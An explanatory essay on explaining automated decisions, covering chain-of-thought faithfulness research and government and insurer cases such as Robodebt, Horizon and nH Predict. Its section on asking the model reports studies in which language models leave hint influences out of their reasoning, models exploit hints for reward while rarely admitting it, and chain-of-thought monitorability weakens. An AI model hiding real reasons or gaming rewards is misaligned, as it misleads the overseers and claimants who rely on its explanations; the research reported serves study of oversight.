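Thirty facts have more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates each fact's share instead of calculating it exactly. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose estimates assume that the facts are independent and that the model is linear. Pay and hours worked are not independent, so a program that varies them separately may score imaginary claimants who earn a full wage for no work, and then base a real person's explanation on the results.

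### Asking the model

If Joan's office used a language model, someone could ask it why it refused her. Many recent models also write out a line of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It reads like a caseworker's notes, but it may lack *faithfulness*, meaning that it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. The researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice exam questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. Further training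 that rewarded correct answers made the explanations only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. In another experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, first plainly and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent depending on the model. Models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but acknowledged hints that they had given a certain answer before only 35.5 percent of the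 time.

No single rate deserves much trust. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 percent in Young's. Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59 percent in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, against 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young suggests that his rate was higher than Anthropic's because his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard and the model may have changed between the studies. When he judged the same 10,276 cases a second way, the overall rate was 82.6 percent. In all of these studies, models often left out something that changed the answer, and a reader who sees only the explanation can't tell when this has happened.

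Joan would probably see even less than the researchers did, because a refusal letter contains the final answer but not the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 percent of the time, while their final answers mentioned it about 28.6 percent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young sees this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that he asked the models to pick one option, and short answers leave most things out. In either case, an office that keeps only the final answer loses the reasoning, which is more informative.

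Exam questions with planted hints also differ from benefit claims, and a chain of thought can be useful without being a complete explanation. Some researchers whom Young cites argue that it may still help a monitor notice dangerous behaviour, which requires only that signs of the behaviour usually appear in the text. Developers have relied on this kind of monitoring but have warned that it may not last. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

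In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought could be monitored compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the passage from the company's model card. OpenAI released Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, so it evidently still finds the text useful. But a deployer can't assume the next model's reasoning will be easier to check than the last one's.

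### Looking at the calculation itself

*Interpretability* researchers study the numbers inside the network instead of relying on the model's own explanation. One technique is the probe, a small program trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model's answer is correct. If the probe succeeds, the network must hold that information, even if it doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Young points to such work as a possible way to detect unfaithful explanations. However, a probe's success doesn't show that the model used the information, because information can be present in a network without affecting the answer.

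Researchers change some of a model's internal numbers and watch the output to find out what affects its answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had added the numbers, its output described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. In this case the researchers could show how the model had done the calculation and that its explanation was wrong.

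They also reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even short prompts took people hours to analyze. The tools have probably improved since then, but a claim like Joan's runs to several pages and, unlike a sum, may have no clear right answer to check the findings against. For now, this research is better at catching false explanations than at giving a true one for every decision a busy office makes.

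### Models that people can read

All these methods leave the opaque model in place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should instead use models that are interpretable by design, such as short lists of rules or scoring formulas with few terms, because explanations added afterwards tend to perpetuate bad practice.

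Her argument depends on what an explanation is. Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as a model, simpler than the original. If the simple model always agreed with the original, the office could use it instead. If it sometimes disagrees, the explanation is wrong in those cases, and a claimant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Exact Shapley values partly avoid this objection because they add up to the true score. But as the fraud example shows, they can still mislead someone about what would change that score.

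Rudin describes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Anyone who reads the list can see that one rule applies only to men and can object to that. With a secret score, a defendant would first have to prove that sex played a part.

Rudin doubts that most high-stakes decisions involve a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its readability. That trade-off is the usual defence of black boxes, and Lundberg and Lee also wrote of it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, claims that black boxes may never be necessary for high-stakes decisions and that most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable alternative. If they don't, nobody has measured the supposed loss of accuracy in most of the cases where people use it to justify a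 black box.

The comparison between Epic's two versions does not establish whether a readable formula has to be less accurate. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, and the boosted trees scored higher at every site, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the older formula. But Epic had also addressed problems with the earlier method, and the hospitals had tuned the new version to their own patients while the old one kept its fixed weights. These changes could account for most of the gain. To isolate the effect of readability, someone would have to fit a simple formula to the same local data, with the same definition of sepsis, and compare it with the trees. Neither of the 2026 studies did so.

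Whether a short formula can match an opaque model surely depends on the task. It has a good chance with a table of facts, such as income, hours and household size, but photographs and free text give it few usable inputs. An office could still use a language model to extract the dates and amounts from payslips, for a clerk or the claimant to check, and then apply a written rule to decide the claim. In Joan's case, the form would have shown "four weeks" beside a five-week payslip, and she could have corrected it.

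A less accurate model may be worth using if its mistakes are easier to reverse. Suppose an opaque model gets 3 percent of 100,000 claims wrong and a readable one gets 4 percent wrong. If claimants overturn a tenth of the opaque model's 3,000 errors, 2,700 remain. If the readable model lets them overturn half of its 4,000 errors, 2,000 remain. Comparing the models' accuracy on the day of the decision leaves out these later corrections. The numbers are invented, and the opaque model would leave fewer errors if few people appealed against either.

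### Are people any easier to explain?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. The paper reviews evidence that human decisions have serious transparency problems too. A caseworker may sincerely say that she refused a claim because of the payslips when the real reason was the claimant's accent, and nobody can check by inspecting her brain.

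In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the double standard argument, which has two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Auditors could run Joan's claim through the model a thousand times, making a different small change each time, without one run affecting the next. They couldn't do this with a caseworker, who would tire and remember earlier versions. Tests on a model can therefore give better evidence of which facts made the difference, provided that the vendor allows them and still has the version that made the decision.

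The second premise is weaker, because people who make decisions can give those who hold them to account more than a view of their inner workings. A tribunal can ask the caseworker whether she noticed the dates on the payslip and which rule she applied, and penalise her if she lies. Her supervisor can explain once that some employers pay every five weeks, and she can apply the lesson to the next odd payslip.

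This reply is only partly convincing. Engineers can retrain a model, and the correction then reaches every office that uses it, although they must check that it hasn't caused new errors elsewhere. Sanctions don't help anyone understand a decision. The fact that nobody can punish a model is a reason to find a person who will answer for it, but not in itself a reason to demand a better explanation of the model's decisions than of the caseworker's.

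A higher standard has better grounds in some situations, as Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. One reason is reach, since a prejudiced caseworker affects only the claims she handles, while a flawed model affects every claim in the city. Another is that the city chose the model. It can't hire a caseworker whose mind it can read, but it can often buy a formula it can read, and it should have to explain why if it doesn't.

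High accuracy could be reason enough to accept a model that can't be explained. People accept treatments whose mechanism doctors don't understand once trials have shown that they work, and they might also accept a model that made far fewer mistakes than caseworkers. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on researchers who defend algorithms that are inscrutable "yet more accurate" than people, and notes that "more accurate" is an important qualifier. When hospitals adopted Epic's first model, however, its accuracy figure came from the vendor.

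## Who answered when governments automated decisions?

Joan's case is invented, but governments have made similar mistakes that affected hundreds of thousands of people. Courts, auditors or public inquiries examined four of these episodes, so we can see who knew about the errors and what they did. Two are Robodebt and Horizon. The others are Michigan's MiDAS system, which applied rules that people had written, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the only one of the four to involve a model that learned from data.

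### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. The tax office learns from employers how much each person earned over the year. Before 2015, when the two records didn't match, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services looked into it and could ask the employer for payslips. The department did about 20,000 of these checks a year.

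In July 2015 it began handing most of this work to a program, which wrote to people whose figures didn't match and asked them to explain the difference, sometimes for years long past. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the old payslips, the program divided their annual income evenly between the fortnights and issued a debt. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The program's decisions stood unless someone objected, and objecting was left to the recipients rather than staff.

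Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 for the year. She is out of work for the other 13, claims benefits for them and truthfully reports no income. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

To see how this becomes a debt, take a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. At an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to

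500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The program therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

In *Fearful and forceless*, Jones puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people. One of them, Felicity de Somerville of Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

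Recipients and welfare lawyers worked out what was wrong soon after the scheme expanded. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and other recipients never heard of the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department kept using averages to raise debts until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid.

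A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year omitted this advice. In a sealed section of its report, the royal commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

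In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate the six people referred to it over Robodebt. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces its reasons. The commission thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, considered repeated investigations oppressive for the people involved, and pointed out that it could not punish anyone or compensate the victims. These are respectable reasons, but the commissioner, Paul Brereton, took part in the decision when he should have stayed out of it, because he had declared a close association with one of the six. Sorensen's *Mistake or misconduct?* describes the meeting at which the commission made its decision. Draft minutes show that Brereton chaired it for an hour and left the room for eight minutes.

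More than 1,200 people complained about the NACC's decision not to investigate Robodebt. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell at the first* reports that the NACC's inspector, Gail Furness, found in October 2024 that Brereton had committed "officer misconduct". The commission agreed to have an independent person reconsider the decision only after its own inspector had found fault.

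The new investigation began in April 2025, and the commission published its report in March 2026. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, it took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, including the six, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both had intentionally misled people whose job was to question the scheme. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, misled officials at the other department in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to Cabinet. Serena Wilson misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017.

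The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It judged that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court cannot use key admissions that witnesses made during the investigation. Inquiries often face this trade-off, since sometimes they can get people to explain themselves only by giving up the option of using what they say to punish them. The NACC also made no recommendations, saying that the government had already carried out the royal commission's proposals on budget submissions and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

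The NACC held its hearings in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that the anti-corruption commission in New South Wales has held public hearings with politicians and that courts still convicted several of them afterwards. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner in charge, had given the risk to later prosecutions as one of her reasons for secrecy, but no prosecutions followed.

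ACOSS (2026), a federation of welfare charities, notes that the four people the NACC found not to be corrupt included Scott Morrison, the minister who started the scheme and later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services. The royal commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) replies that the NACC cleared him of this and confirmed his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading.

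He is right that officers had used averages before 2015, but they did so on a far smaller scale and with more chance for someone to look at the case. The legal advice of 2014 was also against the practice. His defence is stronger on what he personally knew, but it still means that a minister relied on officials, some of whom were misleading one another. Dan Davies, a British writer, calls a structure that absorbs blame in this way an accountability sink.

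The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of civil servants, found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. They included Campbell and Renée Leon, who headed the Department of Human Services when the scheme ended. Leon disputed the finding and said she had worked quickly to persuade a government that was attached to the scheme to end it. The commission could discipline only those who still worked for the government.

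Taxpayers paid the cost. The government refunded more than A$700 million, agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications each month for the risk of an error, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Engineers trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Investigators called it self-learning because it could adjust as new results came in.

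The model took over selecting whom to check, but an official still made the decision. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received the score without any information on why it was high. An official who knows only that a file is suspicious has to look for anything wrong with it, and childcare claims involve so many contracts, invoices and bank statements that there is often a problem somewhere.

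A model like this can also lead to data that seems to confirm its predictions. Suppose two groups of parents each make mistakes in 10 percent of applications. Staff check half of the first group's applications and a twentieth of the second's, so they record errors in 5 percent of the first group's applications and 0.5 percent of the second's. If engineers count every unchecked application as correct, the first group will look ten times as risky, and the model will send staff even more of that group's applications.

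One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority argued that nationality mattered because the right to the benefit can depend on residence status. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that this did not justify using nationality as a sign of risk, and that doing so was discriminatory. The regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros the next year, so the fine was paid by one part of the state to another.

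Being selected for a check could be disastrous for parents because the authority read the law as all or nothing. Suppose childcare costs 10,000 euros a year, the benefit covers 90 percent and the parent must pay the other 1,000, but she can prove that she paid only 800. A proportionate rule would give her 90 percent of the 9,800 euros actually spent, or 8,820, so she would have to return 180 of the 9,000 she received. The authority would demand all 9,000, fifty times as much. It also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on thin evidence, and denied them ordinary repayment plans.

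In this example the model affects the chance that a parent is checked, while the law and the authority's reading of it turn a debt of 180 euros into one of 9,000. The affair's best-known case didn't depend on the model. In 2014 officials suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, even though they hadn't established that any particular parent had done wrong. It is therefore hard to see the model as the main cause of the financial ruin, although it probably had a large influence on who suffered it, and foreign nationals and people on low incomes were more exposed.

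The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the Eindhoven case for years, and the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017. Earlier that year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, had written a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, with two persistent members of parliament, uncovered most of the rest.

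Officials' best defence was that the courts agreed with them. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice and accepted that blame went well beyond the tax authority, criticising parliament and the judges too. In January 2021 public prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The cabinet resigned that month, but Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and stayed in office. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least 30,000 euros, again with public money.

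### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced an old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), rule-based software that compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS could spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period.

When the records didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't answer within about ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they had found work. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest.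 The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

A mismatch in the records can show that somebody made a mistake, but fraud requires intent. Staff used to judge intent by talking to the claimant and the employer, whereas MiDAS treated a lack of response as evidence of it. The agency also cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its workforce, around the time it introduced MiDAS, so claimants who tried to dispute a finding struggled to reach anyone.

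The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement and reversed 93 percent of them. It also reviewed roughly 31,000 cases in which staff had played some part and found that about 44 percent of those were also wrong. The difference suggests that staff prevented many errors, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of claim.

Claimants' appeals and a federal lawsuit in April 2015 exposed the problem, and the agency stopped the fully automated findings that summer. Repayment took much longer. In the main class action, the agency argued that the claimants had sued too late. A lower court agreed, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that most of them could proceed with their claims. In separate litigation, officials argued that the right to appeal had protected claimants well enough, but that argument is weak when people don't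 know about the finding. The state settled the class action for $20 million in 2022, after refunding about the same amount.

Few of the people responsible lost anything personally. The agency's director moved to another state post in 2017. Meanwhile, a fund that received the fraud penalties had grown from about $3 million to more than $150 million in a few years. Like Joan's benefit office, the agency gained from its errors as long as nobody corrected them.

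### The Post Office and Horizon

The technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which from 1999 replaced the paper accounts of *sub-postmasters*, the self-employed people who run local branches. With paper accounts, a sub-postmaster who came up short could check the entries until she found the mistake. Horizon showed her the balance but not the underlying records, and faults in the software could make money appear to be missing. Her contract required her to cover losses caused by her own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated nearly all unexplained shortfalls as such losses. It also brought many of the prosecutions itself.

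About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, a statute required the side relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

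The presumption that a computer was working correctly can mislead a court that sees only the odd results, even if the computer is usually right. For example, if 14,000 branches each balance their accounts once a week, they produce 728,000 balances a year. If the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000, about 73 branches a year will seem to have lost money. If 50 sub-postmasters steal from the till in the same year, the software will have caused more than half of the serious shortfalls, even though 99.99 percent of its balances are free of such faults. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed fault records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office.

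How much the presumption itself mattered is open to dispute. Nick Wallis, a journalist who has followed the affair for years, writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that he knows of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anybody quoted it. But lawyers needn't cite a rule that everyone takes for granted. The Post Office also failed to hand over evidence of faults, so a better rule would have helped only if a court had then insisted on seeing that evidence.

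Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine first told the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. The Post Office later spent over £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. A group of sub-postmasters won in the High Court in 2019, where the judge found that earlier versions of Horizon had not been reliable enough. In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

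A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) summarises the volume's proposals on compensation and its account of the human impact, which Williams called "disastrous". He also concluded that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the software could produce errors while the organisation kept claiming that its data was accurate. The volumes on how this happened have not yet been published. The inquiry says that they are larger and more complex than expected, and that the people Williams intends to criticise must first have a chance to respond.

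This also delays other forums. The police are waiting for the final report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. In June 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred Jane MacLeod, formerly the Post Office's chief lawyer, to a disciplinary tribunal. Computer Weekly reports that the charge concerns her refusal to give oral evidence to the inquiry, not anything she did during the main events. Some 27 years after Horizon's introduction, hardly anyone who accused sub-postmasters has been punished under the law, though many sub-postmasters were.

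Compensation has gone further. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is an average of roughly £120,000 each, paid from public funds.

The presumption is still in force. The government opened a call for evidence on it in January 2025, titled *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (UK Government, 2025). In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing it and admitting challenged computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew the proposal after the minister told them she preferred to act through court rules, according to the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.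 *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026, did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence.

An earlier government defended the presumption in 2024 by arguing that almost every prosecution relies on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could cause long delays. A critic replied, according to Hansard, that evidence so pervasive can hardly remain above the law. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, added that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability and that their criminal courts still function. The proposed clause would also have spared prosecutors from proving reliability in ordinary cases, since it required proof only where someone could reasonably challenge the evidence.

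The Post Office may not have changed its habits since the Horizon scandal. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which a consultancy found in 2024 was probably faulty too. The first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and Lord Beamish complained in the same debate that the Post Office was opposing the appeal, according to Hansard.

### What delayed correction?

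The four systems differ in how easily anyone could read them, and readability doesn't predict how fast the errors ended.

| Case | Kind of system | An early warning | Turning point | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Written rule | Legal advice, 2014 | Government concedes in court, November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Self-learning risk model, with staff decisions | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | Court drops the all-or-nothing rule, October 2019 | About 2½ years |
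| MiDAS | Written rules | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | Agency ends fully automated findings, summer 2015 | About 4 months |
| Horizon | Accounting software | Press report, May 2009 | High Court judgment, December 2019 | About 10½ years |

These figures depend a good deal on the starting point. Claimants in Michigan were appealing before anyone sued, and Dutch families were complaining in 2014. But the one model that learned from data was not the slowest to be corrected from any reasonable starting point.

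Opacity still did harm in each case. Robodebt's letters didn't make the averaging clear, so people paid debts they could have disputed. Post Office defendants most needed the fault records, which were hidden from them. But this was secrecy, which the Post Office and Fujitsu could have ended by opening their files. The Dutch risk score was itself hard to explain, yet a judge could see without understanding it that a parent had fallen 200 euros short and owed 9,000.

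The law delayed correction most in the Netherlands, because parents who went to court lost. In Australia, the law supported the recipients from the start, and the scheme ended once a case reached a court whose ruling the government couldn't quietly ignore. The British presumption falls between the two, since it made a defence harder but not impossible.

The *missing caseworker* explains a lot about how the errors began in Australia and Michigan. An officer who had asked for payslips would have seen the 13 fortnights without pay, and one who had phoned a claimant would seldom have mistaken a failure to reply for fraud. The missing caseworker explains less about why errors lasted, since the Dutch authority had plenty of staff and they enforced the harsh rule themselves. Palmen acted as a conscientious employee should, but it made no difference for years.

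*Management* seems to have done the most to prolong the errors in Australia and Britain, and a good deal to prolong them in the Netherlands. In each country, someone who could stop the system, or who had a duty to tell those who could, received a warning and either set it aside or kept it from the people who should have seen it. In Australia, Wilson misled an ombudsman, and in Britain the Post Office withheld evidence from courts.

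Not all of these managers were dishonest. The NACC cleared four of the six people it investigated, and the Dutch tax authority could cite its court victories. A manager who inherits a system that her predecessors, her lawyers and her minister all approved has some reason to think it lawful. She can also see that finding it unlawful would be expensive. If the method is wrong in one case, it is probably wrong in every case, so conceding one claimant's appeal may mean refunding all the others. Correcting a caseworker's mistake may involve only one claim, but every week that Robodebt kept running added thousands of people who would need refunds if it were stopped.

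## Who answered when companies handed work to models?

The inquiries into Robodebt and Horizon could demand documents and question witnesses, but private companies seldom face inquiries with those powers. When their automated decisions go wrong, outsiders rely on lawsuits, journalists and the companies' own statements, so many facts remain in dispute. In one prominent American case, for example, families accuse an insurer of letting software end elderly patients' care.

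### nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of American health insurers. Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, through which a private insurer provides the government's health benefits for older people. In November 2023, his family and another family sued UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company.

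The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The program estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people receive nursing and therapy after leaving hospital. It bases the estimate on what happened to similar patients in a database of about six million. It also predicts how much function the patient will regain, whether she may have to return to hospital and where she is likely to go next.

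Suppose the program finds five similar patients, who stayed 12, 14, 16, 18 and 40 days. Their average stay of 20 days is a reasonable forecast for planning beds. But the last patient may have had an infection that was not in the program's data on the day of admission. If the insurer uses the forecast as a limit on cover, someone with the same infection loses her cover halfway through a 40-day stay. The two sides' descriptions of nH Predict would fit either a simple statistical table or a neural network, and this problem would arise with both.

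The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates in place of doctors' judgement and made employees follow them under threat of dismissal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. The target seems more likely to have applied to an average over many patients than to each stay, in which case employees could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home sooner. No court has yet found that the company denied anyone care because of such a target.

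UnitedHealth says that doctors make the coverage decisions. It said so to The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) and gave more detail in a court filing (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026). According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and therapists, review patients' stays. They can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator is unsure, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who examines the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

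Coordinators use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review her stay. A forecast could therefore affect a denial that a doctor makes independently. Suppose a patient will be well enough to go home on day 25. If the program estimates 17 days, the coordinator may review her on day 17 and refer her to a medical director, who might wrongly decide that she no longer needs the facility. If it estimates 30 days, the coordinator might not review her until she has recovered. The company says coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgement, so the size of this effect is unknown. The company could help measure the effect by showing how often patients stayed past their estimates and how often doctors approved the extra days.

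### What the court has decided

In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. He was ruling on whether the suit could go ahead and had to assume the allegations were true, so the order contains no finding that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs say.

The five claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these plans must operate. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth had told customers in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. Tunheim held that a court could compare this statement with the company's conduct without ruling on Medicare's standards.

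The court is hearing the families' claim largely because UnitedHealth's documents said that physicians would make the decisions. The case is now mostly about who made them, and much less about whether patients needed the care. If the company proves that its doctors made every decision, it may win even if those doctors were often wrong. Other insurers could probably avoid a similar claim by deleting the sentence about physicians from their documents.

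The plaintiffs nearly didn't get that far, because patients must normally complete Medicare's four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of them had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the final level. Tunheim excused them from the requirement, partly because these tactics, if they happened, would have made finishing the appeals almost impossible. Australia's welfare department had similarly kept Robodebt away from the courts by not appealing when it lost.

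In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose the savings it expected from naviHealth, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, and what its internal AI Review Board said about the program. UnitedHealth had objected to handing over anything from before July 2019, when naviHealth began reviewing stays for it. Elkins ordered it to go back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after that date.

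She did not make the company produce the program's data, rules and source code, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may never learn how the program calculated the number for Lokken. This probably harms their case less than it seems to, because even a complete explanation of the number wouldn't show whether a doctor felt free to ignore it. A performance review that criticised the doctor for ignoring the number would show that.

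Elkins left open whether nH Predict decides coverage. She cited a Senate investigation, which reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase alone isn't enough to tell which caused it.

The plaintiffs are now seeking compensation for what they say they overpaid for their insurance, arguing that a plan in which software decides is worth less than one in which doctors do. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the *filed-rate doctrine*, which generally prevents courts from reconsidering prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the company could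 have raised this defence years earlier. In September UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which denies nearly every allegation.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone in the same position. The case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

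### The "90 percent error rate"

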